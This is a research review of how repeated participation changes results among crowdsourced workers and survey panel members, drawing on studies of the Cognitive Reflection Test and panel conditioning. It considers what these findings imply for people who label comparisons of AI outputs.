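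Removing the experienced workers reduced the difference between the platforms from 0.80 to 0.48 on the scale of the team's statistical model. The team overstates this result by reporting that the difference disappeared. It stopped being statistically significant partly because only 173 workers remained. The gap among these naive workers was 51 points, closer to the other workers' gap than to the panel members'. Prior exposure may account for some of the difference between the platforms, but probably less than half of it.

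Other differences between the two groups could account for the rest. Mechanical Turk workers were younger and less religious, and they did better on attention checks. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023), whose research covered more than 11,000 respondents, list experience, attentiveness and two kinds of intelligence as characteristics that make experimental results differ between samples. Samples from different platforms differ in several of these at once.

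For the disease problem, the team found no sign that exposure weakened the effect, but the test was imprecise. On a scale where 1 means no difference between experienced and naive people, the estimate was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.75). An effect half as strong among experienced people, measured in odds, is just inside that range. The result is compatible with exposure having no influence, but also with it having a larger influence than the average drop in the 2015 experiment.

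The study showed another weakness of self-reports. Among panel members who had failed the initial check, 22% said they had seen the Mount Everest question, compared with 7% of those who had passed. The most likely explanation is that inattentive people simply clicked "yes". Self-reports therefore miss some workers who have seen a question but forgotten it, and include others who answered without reading.

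A larger body of research, however, found that Mechanical Turk samples looked ordinary. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* mentions studies in which workers responded much like other populations, which had eased some of the concern about "professional" participants. Robinson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few studies had shown that prior exposure actually influenced workers' behaviour. If experience routinely spoiled experiments, comparisons with other populations should have found large differences more often. These comparisons are weaker evidence about tasks that workers have met many times, since a survey experiment with new material gives people little to remember.

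### Information that passes between participants

People can also learn about an experiment without having taken part in it. In 2009, before most researchers had moved online, Edlund and colleagues raised the concern that psychology students who had completed a study might tell classmates what it was about, so the classmates would arrive knowing more than the researcher assumed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors* compares how often Mechanical Turk workers, students on campus and people from the local community share information in this way or take part repeatedly. It raises the possibility that laboratory participants are just as likely to do these things, in which case using a laboratory sample would not solve the problem.

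Information shared online lasts longer than conversation between students, which is usually forgotten. A worker can find a forum post months later by searching for the client's name, but few of the workers in Paolacci and Chandler's survey had ever come across such a post.

Participants can also learn about an experiment from the researchers, who often explain its purpose and describe the other conditions afterward, a practice known as debriefing. Robinson and colleagues note that people may later use this information to connect the conditions of a similar study. A debriefed participant can know more about an experiment than someone who has done it several times without an explanation.

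### Which tasks are vulnerable

The experiments suggest that three features make a task vulnerable to prior exposure: a purpose participants can see, an answer they can learn, and a second condition they would not otherwise know about. The classification in the table is partly a matter of judgement.

| Task | Visible purpose | Learnable answer | Hidden condition | Effect among experienced people |
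|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cognitive tasks | no | in some | no | unchanged |
| Trolley problem | partly | no agreed answer | yes | smaller |
| Disease problem | partly | yes, the wordings are equivalent | yes | no clear change |
| Public goods game | yes | yes, keeping the money pays best | yes | disputed |
| Music and hourly wage | no | no | yes | disputed |

Seeing the hidden condition is the explanation with the most direct support, because Chandler's team compared people who saw the other condition with people who repeated their own. This effect is plausible because an experiment with separate groups depends on each person judging one version without thinking of the other. Someone who knows that another version has a bystander on a footbridge may try to answer both consistently. But a hidden condition is not always enough to produce a detectable change, even when the task also has an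 answer to learn, as the disease problem shows.

When a task has an answer people can learn, however, exposure moves them in a predictable direction. The clearest case is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick questions. Workers who had seen it before scored higher. Rewording the questions may not solve the problem, since Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, found that time on the platform affected answers even to questions that were only similar. Bargaining games may be another case. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* cites evidence that the "strength-is-weakness" effect, in which other players leave the strongest player out of their alliances, shrinks as people play more such games. This is likely because players learn that the strongest player is no more necessary for winning than anyone else.

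The evidence that a visible purpose matters is mostly indirect. Tasks with hidden purposes held up well in Zwaan's study, but they also had a within-subjects design and left participants little control over their responses. Seeing the purpose probably matters mainly because people then know what there is to learn. People who don't see it may still get better at a task, as Zwaan's participants did when they sped up, without changing the result the researcher is studying.

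### Where a comparison of AI outputs fits

These experiments did not involve preference labels, so applying their results to annotators requires inference. The purpose of a pairwise comparison is plain because the task is to choose the better output. Annotators usually know that someone will use their choices to judge or improve a model. They may not know which qualities the client cares about most, but they can try to work this out over many tasks.

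Questions of taste have no correct answer, so annotators have little to learn from repeating them if nobody checks their work. But if the client uses test items with known answers, or drops people who often disagree with others, annotators can learn which choices are safe. They may then apply what they learned to pairs where the client wanted their own opinion. This case resembles the Cognitive Reflection Test more than the trolley problem, because experience would push many annotators in the same direction.

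In a pairwise comparison, even a newcomer sees both outputs, so there is usually no hidden condition. The mechanism with the best support in psychology is therefore the least likely to affect pairwise labels, unless a developer gives different instructions to different groups and some people end up in both. Annotators who rate one output at a time have to judge it against whatever they have seen before, and experienced annotators have seen more.

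Reaction-time tasks seem to be protected from the effects of repeat participation, but preference labeling is not, because annotators have time to think and can apply rules they made up during earlier tasks. This experience has more room to influence their labels when two outputs are close in quality than when one is plainly wrong.

The 23% drop in effect size does not measure how often experienced annotators would choose a different output, which is what a developer needs to know. The trolley results come closer because participants chose between two options. Among naive Mechanical Turk workers, 86% were willing to divert the trolley. The figure for experienced workers works out at about 74%, if the two versions were spread evenly across both groups. For pushing the bystander, the figures are 34% and about 28%. Experienced workers were therefore less willing to sacrifice someone in both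 versions. But the two groups were different people, and those who stay on a platform long enough to encounter the trolley problem may have had different moral views from the start.

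## Separating the effect of exposure from the kind of worker who stays

Experienced workers may answer differently from new ones because earlier tasks changed their answers (an exposure effect) or because the people who stay on a platform were different from the start (a selection effect). For a developer who wants fresh judgements, limiting how much each annotator does helps if exposure is the cause, but if selection is the cause, the developer has to recruit different people.

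Researchers have studied this question most closely with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

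x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2x = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents. The other two puzzles also suggest a wrong answer. Psychologists count the correct answers, from 0 to 3, and use the score to measure how readily a person checks a first intuition.

People who say they have seen the cognitive reflection test before score much higher on it. *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures* (Bialek and Pennycook, 2017) combined six studies of almost 2,500 students and Mechanical Turk workers. Those who remembered seeing at least one of the puzzles averaged 1.65 correct answers out of three, and the rest averaged 1.02. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016) found a wider gap among 142 online volunteers, 2.36 against 1.48. If exposure caused these gaps, seeing the test once or twice would raise the average score by more than half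 a correct answer.

### Tracking the same workers

In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) used records to measure how scores change when workers retake the test. They followed 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took it between 1 and 25 times from November 2013 to April 2015. Their main estimate comes from 6,910 workers in the autumn of 2014, whose scores rose by an average of 0.024 correct answers per exposure. The same workers' reports of what they had seen implied a benefit of 0.829 correct answers, about 35 times as large.

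Most workers gave the same answers again. They missed 90% of the puzzles they had missed the previous time and solved 95% of those they had solved. But they became much faster, with the typical time falling from 27 seconds to 11 among workers who took the test at least seven times. The small improvement in scores came almost entirely from people who kept spending time on the puzzles. An annotator who speeds up with practice may therefore still choose the same outputs.

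Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018), in *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*, estimated a larger gain of 0.14 per exposure. The spacing of the tests may explain much of the difference. Half of their repeat participants took their first and last tests at least 221 days apart, while Meyer's autumn series lasted about four months, so they had more time to see the puzzles in other laboratories' studies. Unrecorded exposure probably inflates both estimates, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge for their own.

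An annotator may judge a hundred similar pairs in a row, and neither dataset resembles that kind of working day. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) came closer in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, which gave people many versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle in one sitting. According to Woike, 38 of the 62 participants were wrong from start to finish, 14 were right throughout, and 10 improved. An average over such a group would show a modest shift, even though most people did not change at all and a few changed a lot.

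### Why self-reports exaggerate the effect

Better scorers are more likely to remember the test. Meyer and colleagues could show this because they knew that every returning worker had already seen all three puzzles. Returning workers who wrongly said they had seen none averaged 1.10 correct answers, while those who correctly said they had seen all three averaged 1.97. This gap of 0.87 is almost the same size as Haigh's, even though both groups had seen the test.

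Solving the puzzles also seems to make them more memorable. On their next attempt, workers who had solved all three reported having seen an average of 2.87 of them before, compared with 2.36 for workers who had solved none.

Chandler and colleagues found that self-reported exposure still predicted scores after they adjusted for participants' other characteristics. Such an adjustment does not solve the problem, because researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and they rarely measure how well people remember puzzles.

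Researchers still use self-reports to remove experienced participants. *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning*, a 2026 study of how people understand metaphors, used newer puzzles and dropped people's answers to any they said they had seen. Newer puzzles reduce the problem, but if memory works as it did among Meyer's workers, dropping answers to puzzles that people recognise tends to remove good reasoners and keep people who have seen the puzzles and forgotten them. A developer who asks annotators whether they have done a task before could end up with the same bias.

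### Dividing the gap in two

The observed gap between experienced and new workers is the sum of two parts:

observed gap = exposure effect + selection effect

E − N = (E − E₀) + (E₀ − N)

Here E is the experienced workers' average score, N is the new workers' average, and E₀ is the average the experienced workers would have had without the earlier exposure. Nobody can observe E₀, so researchers substitute a different measure depending on the study design. Those who track people over time use the same people's first score, which isolates the exposure effect if nothing else changed in the meantime. Those who randomly assign some people to the earlier task use the average of the people who did not get it. The selection effect is the difference in first scores between people who later stay and people who leave, if neither group has seen the task before.

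A single comparison of experienced and new workers mixes the effect of exposure with differences between the workers themselves, and so does a comparison of platforms. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, average test scores ranged from 1.11 on the survey platform Pollfish to 2.20 on Prolific. Prolific's members may have scored higher because they had seen the test more often or because they are better at puzzles.

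Meyer's records allow a rough separation of the two effects. The 3,992 workers who appeared once in the autumn of 2014 had an average score of 1.41. The total gap in the table is the difference between that average and the last score of workers who appeared more often (for the busiest group, the score on the seventh test).

| Times tested | First score | Last score | Total gap | Change in the same people | Difference at the first recorded test |
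|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.52 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 1.95 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 7 or more | 1.76 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Workers who took more tests differed more at their first recorded test, but the change within the same workers levelled off at around 0.15. Most of the gap among workers tested two or three times appeared during the study, while about 70% of the gap among the busiest workers was there at the start.

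The selection effect is probably smaller than that 70%, because a worker's first recorded test was often not their first. Meyer and colleagues estimate that only 4% of the busiest group were new to the puzzles, compared with 38% of those who appeared once. Some of the 0.35 must therefore come from exposure before the records began.

To get around this, the team looked at workers who were probably new: those who first reported having seen none of the puzzles, and every later time reported having seen all three. Even in this group, people who took part more often tended to have higher first scores, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). The filter also favours that result, because repeat participants had to remember the test to stay in the group, which good scorers do more reliably, while workers who appeared once had nothing to remember.

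Probable newcomers also gained more correct answers per exposure than everyone else (0.066 compared with 0.023). So a study that starts tracking people after they have experience can miss the period when they learn the most.

Other evidence suggests that people who take the test repeatedly differ from those who don't. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Stieger and Reips, 2016) found that, in a community sample of 2,272 people, those who knew this kind of puzzle were younger and better educated than those who did not. Education predicted scores more strongly than familiarity did.

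### When workers learn about the answers

The small gains in Meyer's main estimate came from a test that usually gives no feedback. In the spring of 2014, the team told workers after the test that the most tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Among the 1,298 who came back in the autumn, the average score was 1.67 before the feedback, 1.93 just after it, and 2.07 when they returned. The total rise of 0.40 is about 17 times the usual gain per exposure. The team did not compare these workers with a similar group that got no feedback, so some of the rise may come from other exposure in the months between.

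Marking answers right or wrong may help less than telling people which answer to avoid. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) gave half of their participants feedback on accuracy partway through a series of bat-and-ball puzzles. On average, the feedback did not add significantly to the effect of repetition, though a few participants consistently improved.

Annotators who take a qualification test may get either kind of feedback, so Meyer's figure of 0.024 is a poor guide to how much such a test would change their labels.

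### Memorised answers to a different question

Another way to separate the two effects is to give workers familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task. Workers who are better at puzzles should do well on both versions, while those who have learned particular answers should have an advantage only on the familiar one.

In a 2014 study of 100 Mechanical Turk workers, Chandler's team tried to separate the effect of exposure from the kind of worker who stays. The number of earlier studies on a worker's record correlated at .23 with scores on the original test, but only at .04 with scores on new puzzles of the same kind. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) This suggests that experienced workers did better on the original test because they knew its puzzles. Scores on the old and new puzzles correlated at .79, a figure Haigh mistakenly reports as the correlation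 between experience and the original test.

The sample was small, and the new puzzles may not have closely matched the old ones. Woike notes that 65% of people solved one puzzle from the same source, compared with 29% for the bat-and-ball problem. An easier puzzle with a less tempting wrong answer may not measure the same thing.

New versions of a test can also miss learning that carries over. Meyer and colleagues later gave workers the three puzzles with different numbers, so that memorised answers no longer worked. Those who had taken the standard test in the autumn averaged 1.61, against 1.35 for those who had not. Selection could explain that gap, but workers who had improved on the standard test also did better on the altered one than their first scores predicted, which suggests that some of them had learned how to solve the puzzles.

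Woike showed the role of memory by changing the question slightly. He randomly gave 1,966 workers one of four versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. One asked for the price of the bat, which is $1.05. Only 21% got this right, and 57% answered 5 or 10 cents, which are the right and the tempting answers for the ball. In another version, the bat cost $1.00, so the right answer for the ball was 10 cents. Other researchers had found that at least 98% of people solve puzzles like this, but 13% of Woike's workers answered 5 cents, the right answer to the original puzzle.

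The workers who made this mistake had done far more tasks on the platform than those who answered correctly (d = 0.8). Experience therefore helped with the original puzzle and hurt with the easy one. A general difference in ability would not produce both results. Three workers wrote to say that the easy version must contain an error.

In a later study, Woike asked people who had seen the puzzle before whether they had memorised anything. A third of those who said they had memorised the answer gave the wrong answer of 10 cents. This helps explain why scores changed so little in Meyer's records, because people who repeat an earlier mistake get the same score again.

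Annotators could make the same kind of error. Someone who has spent weeks choosing the more helpful of two outputs may keep doing so when a new client asks for the safer one, especially if the two tasks look alike on screen. Woike's results make this plausible, but they come from a puzzle with a correct answer that many people had learned.

### Stable rankings and shifted averages

Psychologists have mostly concluded that the test still works despite repeated use, usually referring to its predictive validity, or how well scores predict other things about a person. Stagnaro and colleagues found a correlation of .81 between the first and last scores of 3,302 workers. The first and last scores also correlated about equally with belief in God (−.21 and −.22). Bialek and Pennycook compared experienced and inexperienced people on 23 such relationships. Three differed significantly, all stronger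 among the experienced people.

Predictive validity can survive a shift because a correlation depends on how people compare with one another. If everyone's score rises by the same amount c, then

corr(X + c, Y) = corr(X, Y)

where X is the test score and Y is whatever it predicts. The actual gains were uneven, but they went mostly to people who were already doing well. Among workers who first missed the bat-and-ball puzzle, 21% of those who had solved both of the others got it right the next time, compared with 6% of those who had solved neither. Learning therefore tended to preserve the ranking.

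In 2018, however, Woike found that many experienced workers were getting full marks, so their scores could not be used to rank them against each other. A version with new numbers correlated slightly more strongly with a measure of financial knowledge (.38, against .34 for the original).

The conclusion does not carry over to preference labels, because developers use labels to learn about the outputs. In Stagnaro's data, rankings stayed fairly stable, but the average score rose from 1.33 to 1.54, which raised the share of correct answers from 44% to 51%. If each correct answer had been a vote for output A and each wrong answer a vote for output B, the majority would have switched from B to A. Bialek and Pennycook similarly warn psychologists who compare the average scores of two groups that one group may score higher only because more of its members have seen the test.

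### Designs for auditing labels

An auditor could check whether experience has changed a set of labels if the developer has kept the annotators' histories and included anchor items, which are identical comparisons that annotators judge at several points. The auditor could estimate the exposure effect from changes in each annotator's answers to these items. Estimating the selection effect requires comparing the early answers of people who later left with those of people who stayed, so the developer should keep the records of people who leave.

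Annotators' histories do not include work for other clients, which may have changed the annotators before the records began. Annotators may also remember an anchor item and repeat their old answer, as many workers did with the bat-and-ball problem. This would hide a change in how they judge new material.

Parallel items help with the memory problem. For the programs that differ in their comments, the auditor could write new pairs that differ in the same way and check on newcomers that the old and new pairs are equally hard to judge. Following Woike, the auditor could also include pairs where a habit leads to the wrong choice, such as a pair in which one program has many comments that describe the code incorrectly. If experienced annotators choose that program more often than newcomers do, they are probably applying a rule about comments without reading them.

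Parallel items become less useful as workers become familiar with them. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (2016) introduced a replacement for the three original puzzles, partly because so many workers knew them. By the time Woike wrote in 2019, someone had already posted the answers to the replacement online.

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of an exposure effect. The auditor could recruit new annotators, randomly assign half to make 200 comparisons of code and half to do unrelated work of the same length, and then have everyone label the same new pairs. Any systematic difference between the groups' labels would come from the earlier comparisons, provided that similar people finished both kinds of work. If the comparisons are so tedious that impatient people quit, the difference could instead reflect who stayed.

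Such an experiment does not need to be very large. Suppose 50% of people without practice choose the commented program and 60% of practised people do. If each person judges only one pair, the experiment needs about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be enough if each judged many pairs.

An auditor can randomly assign annotators an afternoon of comparisons, but three years on a platform is impractical to assign. To study the effects of a long career, the auditor has to rely on tracked work histories, preferably ones that begin with each annotator's first task.

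## How survey panels change their members' answers

Panel surveys question the same people every week, month or year to see how their opinions, behaviour or circumstances change. For decades, researchers have therefore recorded which questionnaires each member has answered. They call the effect of earlier interviews on later answers or behaviour "panel conditioning". Many survey questions, like preference-labelling tasks, ask for opinions rather than the solution to a puzzle.

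Researchers who analyse panel data usually assume that answering questions does not change people. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argued that social scientists should worry more about this assumption. Later evidence gives them some support, but many studies have found small effects or none.

### What people learn from an interview

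An interview can prompt people to think about its subject afterwards. Pew Research Center (2021) gives the example of asking people whether they approve of how Nancy Pelosi is handling her job as speaker of the US House. Someone who has never considered this may pick an answer on the spot, then start noticing news about her and have a real opinion by the next interview. The effect may be brief. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* (Toepoel, Das and van Soest, 2009) describes a 2001 study in which new panel members reported following the news slightly more during their first month, then went back to their old habits.

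Thinking about a question can also make an attitude firmer without moving it in either direction. For example, researchers in Australia ask panel members whether accepting immigrants from many different countries makes the country stronger. Members who have thought this through since the last interview should answer more consistently from year to year and across related questions, and say "don't know" less often. Sturgis and colleagues proposed this explanation, called cognitive stimulus theory, in 2009. Annotators' preferences may become firmer in a similar way.

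Panel members also learn how questionnaires work. Asked how much their household spent on food last month, a newcomer may give a round number, while an experienced member may have learned that the researchers want the exact amount. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022), in *Do Response Effects Change Over Time?*, call this process learning, and call what people learn from being asked a particular question content learning. An annotator who moves to a new client keeps their process learning, even if every item there is new.

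Some of this learning helps people finish sooner. In a 1994 study, Mathiowetz and Lair found that people reported fewer difficulties with everyday activities, such as getting dressed, in a later round of a survey than in the first. The researchers suspected that people had noticed that each difficulty they mentioned led to more questions, which they could avoid by answering "no". Halpern-Manners's 2013 dissertation, *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, similarly suggests that people who remember a long set of questions about their job may later say that they are not working. Such answers could distort official unemployment figures.

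### Changed people and changed reports

A panel member's answers can change because the person has changed or because only their reporting has. Researchers need a source other than the survey to tell which has happened. Bach and Eckman (2019) used administrative records in a German study of employment. As unemployed people went through more rounds of interviews, more of them reported joining government labour-market programmes, and the records showed that they had joined. The increase was larger than among comparable people outside the panel, and it grew with each interview.

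In other cases, a change in reporting is the more likely explanation. Halpern-Manners compared new and returning participants in the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour. About 8% of the new participants refused to give information about their telephone, compared with 1% of those who had taken part two years earlier. The returning participants had probably come to trust the interviewers.

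In one experiment, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche found that people who had already answered questions about drunk driving and petty theft were more likely to admit to them later. But Torche and colleagues found that earlier questions about alcohol, cigarettes and drugs led to fewer reports of use. People may have become more or less honest, or the questions may have changed what they did, and often nobody can check which.

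A preference label has the same ambiguity. After months of work, one annotator may have come to like programs with many comments, while another gives identical labels because clients seem to want comments, despite still finding them a nuisance. Clearer instructions might get the second annotator to label by their own opinion again, but they would not change the first one's taste back.

### Knowledge questions and opinions

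Toepoel and colleagues compared two Dutch internet panels in June 2007 to find out which kinds of question are most affected by repeat participation. The 981 trained respondents had spent an average of almost seven years in a panel that answered questionnaires every week. The 2,809 fresh respondents were answering the first questionnaire of a new panel. Both groups got the same nine yes-or-no questions about food infections and pensions.

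| Question | Type | "Yes", trained | "Yes", fresh | Trained panel had met the exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what campylobacter is | knowledge | 25.2% | 13.9% | yes |
| Knows what cross-infection is | knowledge | 80.9% | 76.4% | yes |
| Has heard of the pension foundation Stichting Pensioenkijker | knowledge | 39.7% | 22.0% | yes |
| Knows what salmonella is | knowledge | 98.3% | 98.4% | no |
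| Thought about retirement age in the past year | behaviour | 60.5% | 59.1% | no |
| Expects higher pensions in ten years | attitude | 24.1% | 26.8% | no |
| Expects people to be more satisfied with pensions in ten years | attitude | 10.2% | 9.6% | no |
| Expects many people to retire partially | attitude | 64.0% | 62.8% | no |
| Is retired | fact | 21.8% | 20.9% | no |

Only the first three differences were statistically significant. The gaps were widest for the least-known items, and almost everyone already knew what salmonella was. Toepoel and colleagues conclude that panel conditioning mainly affects knowledge questions.

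The last column suggests another explanation, because the three questions that differed were also the only three that the trained panel had been asked before in exactly the same words. The number of times people had answered the identical question predicted their answers, but the length of their membership did not. The study therefore cannot show whether the attitude questions showed no conditioning because attitudes resist it or because the wording was new.

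A "yes" to these questions may also reflect little learning. Someone who had seen the pension foundation's name in four earlier questionnaires could truthfully say they had heard of it. The two groups also came from separate panels with different recruitment methods, so they may have differed from the start, although adjusting for a wide range of personal characteristics hardly changed the results.

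Halpern-Manners found differences on attitude questions too, using a design that accounts for dropout. He compared the 2008 General Social Survey answers of people who had first taken part in 2006 with those of people who were new that year. The returning group already excluded people who had dropped out after one interview, so he included only newcomers who went on to take part in their second interview in 2010. This left 1,536 returning participants and 1,581 new ones with a similar willingness to continue.

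Of the 297 questions he tested, 35 showed a difference at the usual 5% significance level, when chance alone would produce about 15. After a correction for the number of tests, 18 differences remained at a looser threshold that allows about one false finding in ten. Some involved political opinions. Among returning participants, 67% agreed that people have a right to make hateful speeches in public, compared with 61% of newcomers, and 54% said the current level of public assistance for Black Americans was about right, compared with 44% of newcomers. These are large gaps for a single interview two years earlier, but they are probably overestimates, because they come from the few questions with the strongest evidence of a difference.

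### Sensitive questions

In *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies. Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis for Sensitive Items*, Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020) pooled the evidence on questions that people may find embarrassing or intrusive, such as questions about drug use, sexual partners or undeclared income. They screened 2,355 articles and kept 19 reports, with 154 comparisons between experienced and new respondents. For both attitudes and behaviour, the two groups differed very little on average in how socially desirable their answers were, and the difference was not statistically significant.

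An average near zero can hide effects that go in opposite directions. A few of the reports showed medium or strong effects, some towards more socially desirable answers and some towards less. *Panel Conditioning and Subjective Well-being* found, for example, that life satisfaction ratings in a national household survey barely changed with time in the panel, but mental health scores moved in opposite directions for men and women. The change among women was large and grew over time.

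Burgard and colleagues also analysed the size of the differences regardless of direction, and found that they were smaller when more time had passed since the previous interview, especially for attitudes. The number of earlier interviews did not matter, but about half of the comparisons involved people who had been interviewed only once before, and only 38 of the 154 concerned attitudes. This is too little evidence to rule out an effect on people who have given hundreds of opinions in quick succession.

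### Testing whether attitudes become firmer

*Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) tests whether answering repeated surveys made attitudes firmer among members of Life in Australia, a panel of randomly recruited adults. It uses the answers of 1,333 people who completed the same survey of social cohesion every July from 2018 to 2021.

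One test measured validity, meaning how well questions capture the attitude behind them. For each of five themes, the team took two questions and calculated how much of the variation in the answers a single underlying attitude could explain. If people had thought the issues through, this share should have risen. It rose for social justice and for acceptance of immigrants and minorities, did not change significantly for belonging and political participation, and fell for sense of worth. The two questions on worth asked about people's finances and their happiness over the past year. The pandemic, rather than repeated interviews, may have weakened the link between them.

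Another test was whether people's answers became more consistent from year to year. The correlation between answers in successive years tended to rise for 15 of 28 individual questions and fall for 13, and few of these trends were significant. Even a rise would have been hard to interpret, because giving the same answer every year could reflect either a stable opinion or a habit of clicking "agree". On average, people gave the same answer in all four years to 10.7 of the 28 questions.

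Answers to 13 questions about immigration, inequality and discrimination became slightly more socially desirable, although the team had also expected people to become more candid as they grew used to the panel. About 43% of people moved in the socially desirable direction overall, and 23% moved the other way. Pennay and colleagues suggest that members may come to feel attached to a panel and want its organisers to think well of them.

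The study had no group of new respondents, so these shifts could also be real changes in Australian opinion between 2018 and 2021. The 2018 survey was also the panel's 18th, and 94% of the people in the analysis had joined when the panel began, so any attitudes that became firmer during their first few surveys had done so before the 2018 survey.

### An experiment with weekly surveys

Comparing groups that answer on the same dates keeps changes in public opinion from being mistaken for effects of repeated surveys, and assigning people to the groups at random does the same for differences in who stays in the panel. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did both in the German Internet Panel, whose members normally answered a questionnaire every other month. When the pandemic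 began in March 2020, the team divided 6,397 members at random into eight groups of about equal size. They invited seven of the groups (5,598 people) to answer an extra ten-minute questionnaire every week for 16 weeks, while the remaining 799 kept to the usual schedule. About two-thirds of each weekly questionnaire repeated earlier questions, sometimes with small changes, on subjects such as work, politics and health during the pandemic.

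The extra invitations went to people chosen at random, so the answers of the 799 who did not receive them show roughly how the others would have answered otherwise. Both groups lived through the same pandemic, so news about the virus cannot explain a difference between their answers.

The team compared the groups' answers to the regular questionnaires over the next year and a half. It tested 86 questions, some more than once, for 112 tests in total.

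| Subject of the question | Tests | Differences before correction | Expected by chance | Differences after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions COVID-19 | 22 | 8 | about 1 | 4 |
| Also in the weekly surveys, without mentioning COVID-19 | 29 | 6 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the weekly surveys | 61 | 7 | about 3 | 0 |

The corrected results adjust for demographic characteristics and use the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests in a set. Compared with the control group, weekly survey participants felt less personally threatened by COVID-19 (by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale) and rated their own chance of catching it lower (0.31 on a 7-point scale), but they were more concerned about it in general (0.22 on a 4-point scale). They also more strongly supported increasing the powers of Germany's federal states in a pandemic (0.47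 on an 11-point scale) and felt slightly less depressed (0.18 on a 4-point scale).

Cornesse and colleagues conclude that conditioning was only a minor issue and that most of the 21 differences found before correcting for multiple tests were probably due to chance. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second probably goes too far, since chance would produce only about six differences on average. The Bonferroni correction is designed to avoid even one false finding, so it also discards many real ones. Answers to related questions tend to move together, so false findings can cluster, but eight differences in 22 tests on the subject of the weekly surveys seem too many to explain that way.

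The experiment could also have missed modest shifts, because the control group was small. If opinion on a yes-or-no question were evenly split and all 6,397 people answered it, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points between the groups, or about eight points after the correction. In practice, fewer people answered each questionnaire.

The study is limited in what it can show about new members because everyone in it was already experienced, with at least ten earlier invitations and in some cases 46. The experiment therefore measured the effect of additional surveys rather than the first few. The main analysis also left out people who had received the weekly invitations but never taken part. This weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, although those who did take part did not differ significantly from the control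 group in age, education or other basic characteristics.

### Why the record is mixed

Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Panel Conditioning*, reviewed the research for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They conclude that in panels shared by many clients, conditioning is "not a major, nor even minor, concern", except in cases such as repeated knowledge questions. For those questions, they recommend leaving longer gaps or asking different people each time. Part of their evidence comes from NORC's own panel, AmeriSpeak, where longer-serving and newer members did not differ significantly even on political knowledge, such as which party held the most seats in the Senate.

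The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The AmeriSpeak comparison was not randomised, and Bilgen and Dutwin say that systematic research on shared panels is lacking. NORC also has an interest in showing that its panel is reliable. Still, studies of other panels have found similar results. Pew Research Center found no sign that conditioning had biased its panel's figures on news consumption, partisanship or voting, although joining the panel led to a slight rise in voter registration.

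*The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* (Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner, 2025) examined an Austrian election panel in which some people had answered up to 23 questionnaires. People with more experience were slightly less likely to fail an attention check, by about 0.3 percentage points per questionnaire. They were no more likely to rush, to give the same answer to every item in a list, or to express extreme opinions. The list was about immigration and had appeared in 18 of the 23 questionnaires, so members had had many chances to become careless with it. However, the researchers did not test whether experience moved people towards one side of the immigration issue.

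Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Cornesse and colleagues suspect that some published effects are chance findings from studies with many tests, and that studies with no effect are less likely to be published. Both would make conditioning look more common than it is. But studies that begin with experienced members can miss changes from the first few interviews. The effects that do appear tend to involve identical questions, short gaps between interviews, or a subject that the earlier interviews dwelt on.

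### The survey question closest to a preference label

A preference label most resembles an answer to an attitude question, because the annotator gives an opinion rather than reporting a fact. This is an inference, since none of these researchers studied comparisons of AI outputs. The closest match is probably *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013), which examined questions about attitudes and preferences that people find hard to answer. New respondents said "don't know" significantly more often than trained ones, but the preferences that people did express did not differ systematically between the two groups.

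If annotators behave like survey panel members, experience should make them more willing to choose without changing the average choice much. Many labelling tasks have no "don't know" option, so a newcomer without an opinion has to pick a side. Experienced annotators might therefore make fewer arbitrary choices, which would be an improvement.

Some labels also depend on knowledge. An annotator deciding which of two medical answers is accurate may look up an unfamiliar term and remember it the next time. Survey researchers have found the most consistent effects of repeat participation on knowledge questions, and here too the change would often improve the label.

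The design of the labelling form could matter as much as the type of question. If marking an output as unsafe opens five more questions, annotators may learn to mark fewer outputs as unsafe, as survey respondents seem to have learned to report fewer difficulties with everyday life.

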